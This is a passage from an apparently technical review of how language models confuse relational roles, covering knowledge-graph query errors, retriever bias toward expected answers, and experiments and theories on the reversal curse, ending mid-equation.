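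The overall scores are a poor guide to role confusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of all the models, at 62%, but scored close to zero on questions that asked for a sorted list of names. It had often added the values used for sorting as an extra column, which made the whole answer count as wrong. To set such cases apart, Feng and colleagues also measured how far the part of the graph that a query matched, Ĝ, overlapped with the part it should have matched, G:

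overlap = |G ∩ Ĝ| / |G ∪ Ĝ|

An extra column doesn't affect this number. A reversed arrow usually lowers it, but so does a misspelled name or a wrong relation. Only the hand-annotated failures identify direction errors specifically, and those came from two models that are now old.

*STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly and sorted the failures by cause. For graph questions where the prompt contained all the necessary facts, it defined seven failure patterns, one of which is "relation directionality confusion". The seven patterns together accounted for 64 failures in 1,200 questions, so direction confusion affected at most about 5% of the questions, and probably far fewer.

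GPT-5.2 also did the sorting, by comparing its own reasoning with the correct reasoning and choosing a pattern from the list, so the labels are less reliable than careful human ones. Chen and colleagues expect the confusion to arise where a graph contains both a relation and its inverse, or two relations that resemble such a pair. If they are right, storing both "pays for" and "is paid for by" might make a graph harder to query, even though the model would not have to reverse a relation itself.

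Chen and colleagues then used the failures to generate new questions with the same difficulties. Ten models scored between 44% and 55% on the graph questions that needed reasoning but no outside facts. Those scores combine all seven patterns, and they don't estimate ordinary error rates because the researchers designed the questions around a model's known weaknesses.

### Why the rates differ

The audit of the research agent found distorted direction or meaning in about one triple in 370, whereas reversed direction was a frequent error in the sample from CypherBench, so the two results seem at first to disagree.

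| Study | What the count is a share of | What fixes the relation | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | All extracted triples | The model's own wording | Not explained |
| Zhang and Zhang | Errors on given pairs | A list of nine relations | Two student annotators |
| Feng and colleagues | Failed queries | A schema with set directions | The researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | Failed answers | A graph in the prompt | GPT-5.2 |

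Much of the gap comes from the denominators. To turn a share of failures into a share of all queries, one has to multiply it by the failure rate:

share of all queries = failure rate × share of failures

GPT-4o failed on about 40% of the questions. If, hypothetically, a fifth of those failures had contained a reversed arrow, the error would have appeared in 8% of all its queries. The research agent's 16 distorted triples are only 0.27% of its total but 11% of its faulty triples, so someone who had sampled only the faulty ones might well have called distortion a frequent error.

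A query also gives a model more chances to fail than a triple does. If the model reverses each arrow with probability e, independently of the others, a query with k arrows contains at least one reversal with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. For two arrows and an e of 2%, this is about 4%. In CypherBench, accuracy fell as questions involved more relations, though partly for other reasons.

How a system defines its relations also affects the risk of reversing them. The research agent can write "exacerbates" or "results from" to suit the order in which it has put the two entities. CypherBench's company graph has "subsidiaryOf" but no "hasSubsidiary", so a model that starts its query from the parent company, as is natural given the wording of the Coca-Cola question, must point the arrow back to the parent.

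Extracting relations in free wording partly postpones this problem. If an agent extracts "funds", "reimburses" and "is covered by" from different policies, someone has to convert these into one relation with one direction before anyone can list all the payers. That conversion can introduce the reversals that the extraction avoided. Shi and colleagues didn't need to convert their triples this way, so their low error rate doesn't include errors from this step.

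Differences in checking are harder to measure. A program can detect a failed query by comparing its results with those of a reference query, but deciding whether a page states a relation takes judgement, and a lenient checker will find fewer faults. The disputed labels in Zhang and Zhang's data suggest that human error could easily exceed a rate as low as 0.27%, so that figure is unlikely to be precise, even for the system that produced it.

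### Finding the wrong passage

Many systems answer from retrieved text instead of a knowledge graph. They usually start with a dense retriever, which turns the question and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by similarity. The retriever is built on a language model, so it also draws on facts learned in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether this makes it favour passages that mention the expected answer, even if they are about a different relation.

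For each fact, they took the usual answer and an alternative of the same type. They then measured how strongly the retriever's underlying model expected the usual one:

x = log p(usual answer) − log p(alternative)

Both probabilities come from a prompt that gives the subject and the relation, such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". A positive x means the model gives the usual answer the higher probability. Avigad and colleagues kept only facts with a positive x and a single-token answer, and sampled 1,000 of them for each of eight retrievers.

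In one example, the question was which country Mukul Roy is a citizen of. The usual answer is India, and the alternative was Bulgaria. The retriever had to rank two sentences, one stating that he has citizenship in Bulgaria and the other that he died in India. Only the first is about citizenship, but it contains the unexpected country. The eight retrievers ranked the sentence with the wrong relation higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the retriever. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest of the eight, had the highest rate.

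The preference grew with the model's confidence. The wrong relation scored higher in 41% to 75% of cases in the half of each sample with larger values of x, compared with 29% to 55% in the other half. Across individual facts, x correlated positively but modestly with the difference in ranking scores for every retriever (0.13 to 0.30).

A retriever should find what the documents state about the question, especially when they contain something new, even though ranking the false Bulgarian sentence lower might protect the user. Avigad and colleagues also tried questions with several correct answers, and the retrievers still ranked passages higher if they contained the answer the model had already learned. That experiment shows the general bias without any false statements, but it doesn't compare the right relation with a wrong one.

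The results varied greatly between relations. The table shows how often the sentence with the wrong relation ranked higher, for three of the retrievers.

| Relation in the question | DPR | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | 48.9% | 71.4% | 97.5% |
| Owned by | 96.4% | 56.7% | 82.9% |
| Applies to jurisdiction | 78.5% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Place of birth | 6.2% | 3.6% | 41.1% |
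| Diplomatic relations | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ownership and employment are the closest of these relations to paying and regulating, since they often link organisations that have several ties to each other. For a question about ownership, the competing sentence stated that the subject was a member of the other entity or worked for it. High error rates on such questions suggest that models may also struggle with questions about payers. The jurisdiction figures are less worrying than they look, because some competing sentences stated that the subject was located in the place concerned, which is at least weak evidence about jurisdiction. Part of the variation is probably due to how close the substituted relation is to the original.

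These percentages apply only to facts where the model already leaned towards the usual answer, and to single sentences built from templates. Real passages are longer and mention more entities. The bias could be weaker there, because each name has less influence, or stronger, because the words stating the relation make up less of the text.

In a system that answers from retrieved text, this bias could lead the system to name an organisation with a different role from the one asked about. Suppose the retriever's model strongly associates a drug with the agency that licensed it. When a user asks who pays for the drug, passages about the licence may outrank the insurer's coverage policy. Systems often pass only the top few passages to the model that writes the answer. If the policy is not among them, that model must decline to answer, rely on what it learned in training or take a name from the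 passages it has. The agency is the obvious candidate in those passages, and the system can cite a genuine document that mentions it.

If both passages reach the model, a current model should usually pick the right one, because recent models read plain statements of a relation well. Avigad and colleagues did not test this second step, so their percentages are not error rates for finished answers. They warn that the bias can bring up outdated answers when facts change, as when a drug moves to a new payer.

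### Law, insurance and public benefits

Legal research tools also answer from retrieved text, and they have to keep courts, parties and regulators apart. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of its answers, meaning that it made a false statement or a claim that the cited source did not support. Some of these errors were role confusions, in which a tool confused what a court had decided with what one of the parties had argued or done. The percentages cover all hallucinations, including misread rulings, and apply to the tools as they were in 2024.

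No published study appears to test payer, regulator, beneficiary and access requirement together. Conclusions about health insurance and public benefits have to come from studies of other kinds of text, where models handle a plainly stated relation better than a condition attached to it. None of those studies used a coverage policy or a benefits handbook, where one sentence may name an insurer, a government programme and several groups of patients.

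An accuracy score on insurance or benefits questions would mix role confusions with other errors. A system that wrongly tells a family it qualifies for a payment may have used last year's income limit, made an arithmetic mistake or applied a rule meant for another group, and only the last is a role confusion. To count role confusions separately, researchers would need documents in which people had already marked the four roles. They could then build a table with a row for each true role and a column for each role the model assigned. One cell would give the number of payers labelled as regulators, and an extra "missing" column would record the access requirements that the model left out.

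## Training experiments on the reversal curse

In reading tests and working systems, the model usually has a document that states the relation. When a model answers from memory, it has only its weights, and the reversal curse shows that its answers depend heavily on the order in which its training texts named the two entities.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They mainly used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new texts. Using made-up facts let them control the order in which they presented each one.

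### Invented people, taught in one order

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description. Daphne Barrington, for example, directed a virtual reality film called "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people, every training sentence gave the name first, and for another 30, the description came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts in the dataset can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, for a total of 3,600 documents.

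The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. They then tested each model on the people whose facts had appeared in only one order in training, using ten new wordings per person. The table gives the largest model's accuracy.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
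| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is lower than the 96.7% score partly because answers had to match the key exactly, which is easier for a name than for a long description. When the questions reversed the order used in training, the model failed almost completely. Changing the training settings did not help the smallest GPT-3 model or Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. Training the smallest GPT-3 model on a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help either.

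A score of zero could still hide some learning, if the model had linked the description to the name too weakly to produce it. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one from the training set:

log p(right name | description) − log p(random name | description)

If a model had learned any link from the description back to the name, the right name should be more likely on average than a random one. None of the 12 training runs, three for each of the four model sizes, showed a statistically significant difference. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. Each run compared only 30 names, so the test could have missed a small effect, but there was no hint of one in the expected direction.

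Zero is also lower than a model would score by picking names at random. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored it on a choice between four names, where guessing would give 25%. It got almost none right because it always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. This bias may explain part of the failure.

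In a later experiment, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) used the same kind of data but also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to output names from the set at random, with no description. This removed that handicap by giving the model practice in producing every name. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still failed to give the name from the description, even with 16 tries at each question, so the missing link from description to name is a separate problem.

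### Real celebrities and their parents

To test whether the same thing happens with real-world facts, Berglund and colleagues took 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. It succeeded for only 33%, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as success. For instance, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when asked about her.

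The 79% and 33% figures have different denominators. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming the parent on those pairs is 100% by construction. Comparing 79% with 33% therefore understates the gap.

The cause of the gap is less certain, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 had read. Articles about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, while few texts start with her. One question also begins with a famous name and the other with an obscure one, so the effect of direction can't be separated from the effect of fame. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the first Llama models had no such training and also named parents much more often than children.

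### Reversed instructions

The remaining experiment used 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Some Llama models were trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For both groups, the training data also included the question followed by its answer for 1,000 of the pairs, and the test used the other 100.

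Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80% when the training instructions put the question before the answer, and below 7% when they put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few correct answers in the second case to chance, since a model can reuse an answer from training that happens to suit a similar question.

These instructions are rules with a condition and a response, so the result is relevant to access requirements. A handbook can say "dispense D once the patient has passed T" or "once the patient has passed T, dispense D". A model fine-tuned on only one of these wordings might fail when a question gives the second item and asks for the first, although the experiment did not include such rules.

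### The same facts in the prompt

Models may still be able to reverse a fact that is in their prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement about an invented person in the prompt and asked for it in reverse, GPT-3 scored 100% at nearly every size and never less than 96%. The test was easy because the prompt contained only the relevant statement and three solved examples, so a model could do well by copying.

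Lampinen and colleagues made the test harder by putting the whole training set in the prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Flash still chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it had got almost none right, so neither the logic of the question nor the strange names can explain the failure. Small, old models can have trouble even when the facts are in the prompt. In a test with fathers and sons in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name.

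*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in the shorthand "A is B" does not always produce a valid reversal, so a fair test needs the converse relation.

In a test that accounts for this, Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They then checked whether it preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp". Gemini again did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin than in the test with celebrities.

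They also found a case where fine-tuning alone gave better-than-chance results in reverse. The facts belonged to a system of 110 categories with shared properties, again under nonsense names. With real names, a model might learn that birds include eagles and be tested on whether eagles are a type of bird. It may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer the answer. Facts about a real drug are also usually connected to other facts, so a model should fail less completely on them than on isolated sentences about invented people.

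### Likely sentences and human memory

One objection to these experiments is that language models learn to predict what people write, which is different from what is true. A model might have worked out who directed the film but give the name a low probability because it does not expect anyone to write that sentence. Berglund and colleagues accept that they cannot test directly whether a model has made the deduction. Their reply is that people do write facts in both orders, often in the same document. If n is a name and d its description, and n′ and d′ are a name and a description paired at random, then in ordinary text

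P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′").

After training on "n is d", where n is a name and d is a description, a good predictor should raise the probability of "d is n", but the fine-tuned models did not. This argument is persuasive because it treats the result as a failure at prediction, the task the models were built for. Many of the test prompts were also direct questions, such as "Who is [description]?", which a name would naturally follow.

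Another objection is that people have the same weakness. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people found backward recall harder than forward recall. In one, from 1995, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected only backward recall, which suggests people may use different processes for the two. Someone who reads once that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother might well not recognise her name a month later.

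Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero. The comparison with humans is also loose, because the human studies they cite concern memorised sequences, not facts about people, and a person who learns an interesting fact can think about it in both directions while learning it. Direction affects human recall too, so its effect on models is less surprising, but human memory offers no parallel for a model that answers 97% of questions in one direction and almost none in the other.

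Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences may not resemble the training that produces a model in the first place, but two other 2023 studies, which Berglund and colleagues discuss, suggest that the problem also occurs outside fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented data and saw the same complete failure in reverse. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights, and found that texts in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts in the reverse order. There are several competing explanations for this.

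### Choosing from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned open chat models on the invented people who had appeared in only one order. They then tested the models with open-ended questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives results for four of the models. Scores on the open-ended questions measure how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the response. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

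| Taught first | Question gives | Format | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Name | Open | 95.6 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| Name | Description | Open | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Name | Name | Four options | 66.8 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Name | Description | Four options | 70.3 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Description | Name | Open | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
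| Description | Description | Open | 91.0 | 86.1 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| Description | Name | Four options | 25.5 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Description | Description | Four options | 27.8 | 31.4 | 22.3 | 26.7 |

The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. On multiple-choice questions with four options, they did well in both directions for people whose names came before their descriptions in the training text. For people whose descriptions came first, they did no better than guessing, even on questions they could answer without the options. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 95.8 on open questions asking who matched a description, but only 26.7 when it had to choose the name from four options.

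Lin and colleagues explain this by a "thinking bias" in which models start from names when they recall facts about people. If a model learned the name first, it can use each name in the question or the options to recall the description and check whether it fits. If it learned the description first, it recalls nothing from the names and guesses.

In a test of this explanation, models wrote down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fine-tuned models began that fact with a name in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and question type. Chat models that had not been fine-tuned did so in 91% to 100% of cases when asked about real celebrities. In the middle and later layers, names also scored higher than descriptions on a measure of how much each word affected the answer. Extending training from 3 passes through the data to 20 made no difference to the multiple-choice scores.

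This is good evidence that the models rely on names, though Lin and colleagues leave the cause open. They also conclude from the name-first results that models can understand that "A is B" implies "B is A", but this conclusion is more doubtful. A model could pick the right option by recalling the description of each name in the list, which needs only the name-to-description direction it learned.

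The bias is harder to apply to payers and drugs. Both are referred to by name, so the bias doesn't clearly predict which one a model would start from.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), the broadest recent test of the reversal curse, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for the entity that came later in the source text, and a reverse question asked for the one that came earlier. For example, one article introduces the band Love and Money and then its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of another group.

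Calderon and colleagues limited their main comparison to facts that a model had stored, meaning that it could supply the later entity when given the original text up to that point. They worded each question two ways and collected eight answers to each wording. They counted a model as knowing a fact in a given direction if most of its gradable answers to both wordings were right.

When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning raised the direct figure by 12 points and the reverse figure by 19, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse without reasoning. Reasoning narrowed the gap for nine of the 13, but not for Google's small open Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to work step by step.

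The choice of facts could have favoured direct questions, because the test for whether a model had stored a fact asked for the same entity as the direct question. But the gap remained with all the facts included, and also in comparisons limited to answers of the same type, such as people or places.

GPT-5's 74% and GPT-3's zero do not measure the same thing. GPT-5's training data probably contained many of these facts in both orders, so the model may not have had to reverse them. Berglund and colleagues expected large and varied training data to hide the problem in this way, except for entities that few texts mention.

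On multiple-choice versions of the questions, no model did worse in the reverse direction than in the direct one, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. As with the Llama models, though, a model could pick the right option by recalling facts about each option in the familiar direction.

Chaudhry and colleagues show how reasoning can exploit this. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about some of the invented people by rewarding correct answers, then tested it on others. One question it answered correctly was who had swum with the mythical Kraken. The model went through the names one at a time, recalled each person's description and rejected those that did not fit, until it reached the free-diver.

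This guess-and-check method scored well above ordinary fine-tuning but far below what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt. The method fails if the model never guesses the right name, or if it recalls a description incorrectly while checking it. It might suit questions about payers in a country with only a few insurers, since the model could check them all.

GPT-5 may not have worked this way on Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models trained for it recover 40% to 65% of the missed facts they had stored, but no more than 20% of those they had not stored. They think reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact it already has. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and no published reversal test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

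### From a missing answer to a wrong role

The reversal curse is a failure to recall the right entity, which is different from calling a payer a regulator. It can still lead to role confusion, because a model that cannot recall the right name often gives another one. When Lin and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B who directed "A Journey Through Time", it answered without any sign of doubt that the director was "none other than Cora Bellingham", another of the invented people.

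When a test uses real facts, a model's wrong answer may be related to the question. One reverse question in Calderon and colleagues' test was whose activities the FBI had tried to subvert by placing an operative in the local Black Panther organisation. The correct answer was Fred Hampton, but GPT-5-mini named the Black Panther Party. Their main grader marked this as partly correct, and their scores leave out partly correct answers, so the reported accuracies do not reflect mistakes of this kind.

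The same could happen in the invented case if different roles tend to appear in different orders. Suppose the training texts say "I pays for D" but "D is licensed by A". The model then learns to recall A, but not I, when given D. When asked who pays for D, it may answer A, which is a borrowed answer. The reversal curse could plausibly lead to role confusion in this way, but these studies do not count how many wrong answers named an entity with a different role, so it is unknown how often this happens.

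Offering the model a choice between A and I would help identify the cause. If it picks I, it had probably learned the fact but could not retrieve it from D. If it picks A again, it may have learned the wrong relation, but that result is weaker evidence because Lin and colleagues' models also chose wrongly from a list when they had learned the fact and could state it without a list.

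## Theories of why the reverse direction is not learned

Training on the sentence "I pays for D" makes a model more likely to produce D after I. It need not affect what the model produces after D, and the simplest mathematical explanation of the reversal curse starts from this point. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a small model that reads one token, x, and scores every candidate y for the next one:

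score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

Θ is a matrix of learned weights. If each token's vector is one-hot (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), the score is the entry of Θ in x's row and y's column. Training on "x y" raises that entry but not the one in y's row and x's column, which is the score for the reverse query.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the model doesn't learn the general rule from other pairs that appear in both orders. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the loss on the training sentences can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the one unseen reversal stays high. They found the same asymmetry in a one-layer transformer.

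### An empty block in the weights

An attention head applies two matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, to whatever it copies. Zhu and colleagues merged them into one. Ma, Huang and colleagues kept them separate in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). Both versions can store the same facts, but gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, leads to different solutions.

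Their one-layer model answers queries that consist of an entity and a relation. They fixed its attention so that both always count equally, which gives

scores = ½Wz_s + ½Wz_r

where z_s is the entity's vector, z_r is the relation's vector and W is the product of the two matrices. The entities have one-hot vectors. The reverse relation has the same vector as the forward one with its sign flipped, an idealisation of the finding that relations between words often correspond to steady directions among their vectors.

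Suppose each training fact gives an insurer and then the drug it pays for. The matrix W has a row for each possible answer and a column for each possible input. Answers and inputs can each be insurers or drugs, so W divides into four blocks, plus a column for the relation.

| | Input is an insurer | Input is a drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is an insurer | Insurer to itself | Drug to its insurer (reverse queries) |
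| Answer is a drug | Insurer to its drug (forward facts) | Drug to itself |

Many versions of W fit the forward facts, including some that also answer the reverse queries. Gradient descent tends towards the W with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score every correct training answer at least 1 higher than the alternatives. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when the matrix consists of a few repeated patterns. Ma and colleagues proved that, if only one W attains this minimum, training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block empty, so the right insurer gets exactly the same score as the other insurers.

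Two facts are enough to show this: I₁ pays for D₁, and I₂ pays for D₂. Their solution gives these weights.

| Answer | I₁ | I₂ | D₁ | D₂ | "pays for" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I₁ | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| I₂ | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| D₁ | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| D₂ | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The scores for "I₁ pays for" are the sum of the I₁ column and the "pays for" column. (The shared factor of ½ doesn't affect the ranking.) D₁ scores 3/4 and everything else scores −1/4, so the right answer leads by 1. The scores for "D₁ is paid for by" are the D₁ column minus the "pays for" column. Both insurers score 1/6 and both drugs score −1/6, so the model ranks insurers above drugs but gives the two insurers the same score.

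A borrowed answer could arise in the same way. If the training data contained "D₁ is licensed by A₁", the D₁ column would raise the score of the agency A₁ but not that of I₁, and only the weights for the relation could lower the agency's score again. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

### Identity statements

To fix this, they add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences fill the two blocks that link each entity to itself, and this changes which W has the smallest norm.

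For one pair, a and b, let f be the weight from a to itself, l from a to b, g from b to a, and m from b to itself. Leaving aside the weights that all entities share, the nuclear norm of these four numbers is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

With forward facts alone, l is 1 and f and m are 0, so the norm is 1 + |g| and is smallest when g is 0. Identity statements raise f and m to 1. For g between 0 and 1, the norm is now √(4 + (1 − g)²), which falls from about 2.24 at g = 0 to 2 at g = 1. Filling the reverse entry therefore lowers the norm, because all four weights can follow one pattern. The full proof, which includes the shared weights, shows that g must be positive and that the right answer gets the highest score. When Ma and colleagues trained the one-layer model on ten pairs, its weights matched the theory both with and without the identity statements.

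They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model, on 100 randomly matched couples. When trained only on statements like "The husband of Alice is Bob", the model had about zero accuracy in completing "The wife of Bob is". Adding identity statements to the training data raised accuracy to about 50%. Results were similar for parents and children.

But the plain version of the remedy failed. With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse facts, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The version that worked used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact. The first of these sentences adds no information logically, but it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice", so it is a larger hint than the one in the theorem. Some of the remaining errors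 still came from copying the name in the question.

Accuracy also fell sharply as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and about 10% for three-token names. The theory gives every entity a single token, so it doesn't predict this drop.

The nuclear norm result comes from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025). In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, they found that a one-layer model with a merged matrix could not make this kind of inference. They also found that the same tendency produces false conclusions. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion weights on invented people, giving a city for everyone but a language for only a fifth of them. The models then ranked the language of a person's city at or very near the top of ten candidates. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as one between a person's country and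 a programming language. In 17 of 20 tests, the right answer under the arbitrary link had an average rank below 2, where 0 is the top. Some of those results are weak, because a model that knew only the right category of answer would average 2.

For relational roles, this could lead to wrong inferences as well as correct ones. A model that has seen several agencies both license and pay for drugs might infer that agency A pays for drug D merely because A licenses it.

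### Learning to fill in hidden words

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds, in any order. In training, they learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Training on "A is B" therefore sometimes requires predicting A from B, which next-token prediction never requires for that sentence.

This seems to explain why these models suffer less from the reversal curse, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that learning to fill a blank before B in training does not guarantee that a model can fill one after B. A reverse query such as "B is ___" requires the latter.

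The paper closes the gap for a one-layer model. There, the support that B gives to the answer A is a product:

support = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored weight from B to A, and α is the attention from the blank to B. Many current models use relative positional encodings, in which the distance between two tokens affects the attention but not the content that the head copies, so Y(A, B) is the same wherever B appears. Each training step on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B) and lowers the weights from B to other answers, and the reverse query uses the same weight. Training a left-to-right model on "A is B" instead raises Y(B, A), the weight from A to B. It leaves all the weights from B unchanged, because B has not yet appeared when the model predicts it.

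The reverse query also needs enough attention on B. For RoPE, the most common relative encoding, the paper proves that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average. The proof assumes a particular statistical relation between the vectors that determine attention. The paper calls this assumption an idealisation and doesn't claim that it holds in real models. Another theorem shows that when a small training step in the forward order updates the stored weights, it also reduces the loss in the reverse order. The theorem gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so it cannot predict a model's final accuracy.

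To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer models on strings that contained a lowercase letter, its capital and filler symbols, always with the lowercase letter first. The masked models scored at least 96.9% in that order and 34% to 56% when the capital came first, depending on the length of the string. Left-to-right models scored 0% in reverse. Changing only the positional encoding had a large effect on the masked models:

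| Encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute (position changes the copied content) | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi (distance only adds a constant to the score) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

This is the best evidence for the theory, which predicts the same ranking. With ALiBi, the attention scores in the two orders are perfectly correlated. An explanation based only on the training task would not predict any difference between the three models, since they all had the same task.

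The researchers also fine-tuned five larger models on facts stated in one order. The table shows the models' accuracy in the reverse order on facts about parents and children and on T-REx, a set of facts with various relations.

| Model | Training | Taught parent, then child | Taught child, then parent | T-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Masked | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
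| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Next token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | Next token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The gap is large, but the parents and children come from Berglund and colleagues' data on real celebrities, so some models may have already known some of the answers. In LLaDA, the probability of the right reverse answer rose during fine-tuning, which prior knowledge alone would not explain. The paper describes Qwen-3.5 as a reasoning model, but answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning would help.

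The masked models' success is also easy to overstate, because they had practised naming A when given B and only the word order was new. The left-to-right models had never practised naming A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this practice matters. When they never hid the first entity during masked training, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

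### Names and concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that transformers do not learn the reverse direction because they fail to bind what they learn about an entity into one concept. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain or a network joins separate pieces of information into a whole.

Wang and Sun first removed names, representing each entity and each relation as a single token with its own learned vector. The training data gave every fact in both directions for one group of entities, and in only one direction for a second group. They scored the model on the missing directions by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. Ordinary left-to-right transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are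 somewhat favourable because they are the best test scores each model reached during training.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Ordinary transformers got 0.0% of the reverse questions right, whatever their depth. They propose two reasons for this result.

One explanation, called inconsistency, is that the model represents an entity differently depending on whether it appears in the question or is the answer. When a drug appears in the question, the lower layers build its vector from its name, but when the drug is the answer, the upper layers form a vector from which the model can produce the name. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two vectors match, so what the model learns about the drug as an answer may not be available when someone asks about it.

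Entanglement is a mixing of different entities during learning. Let a and b be the vectors of two entities, and let α and β be the activity that their names cause in the layer below. One training step with step size η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

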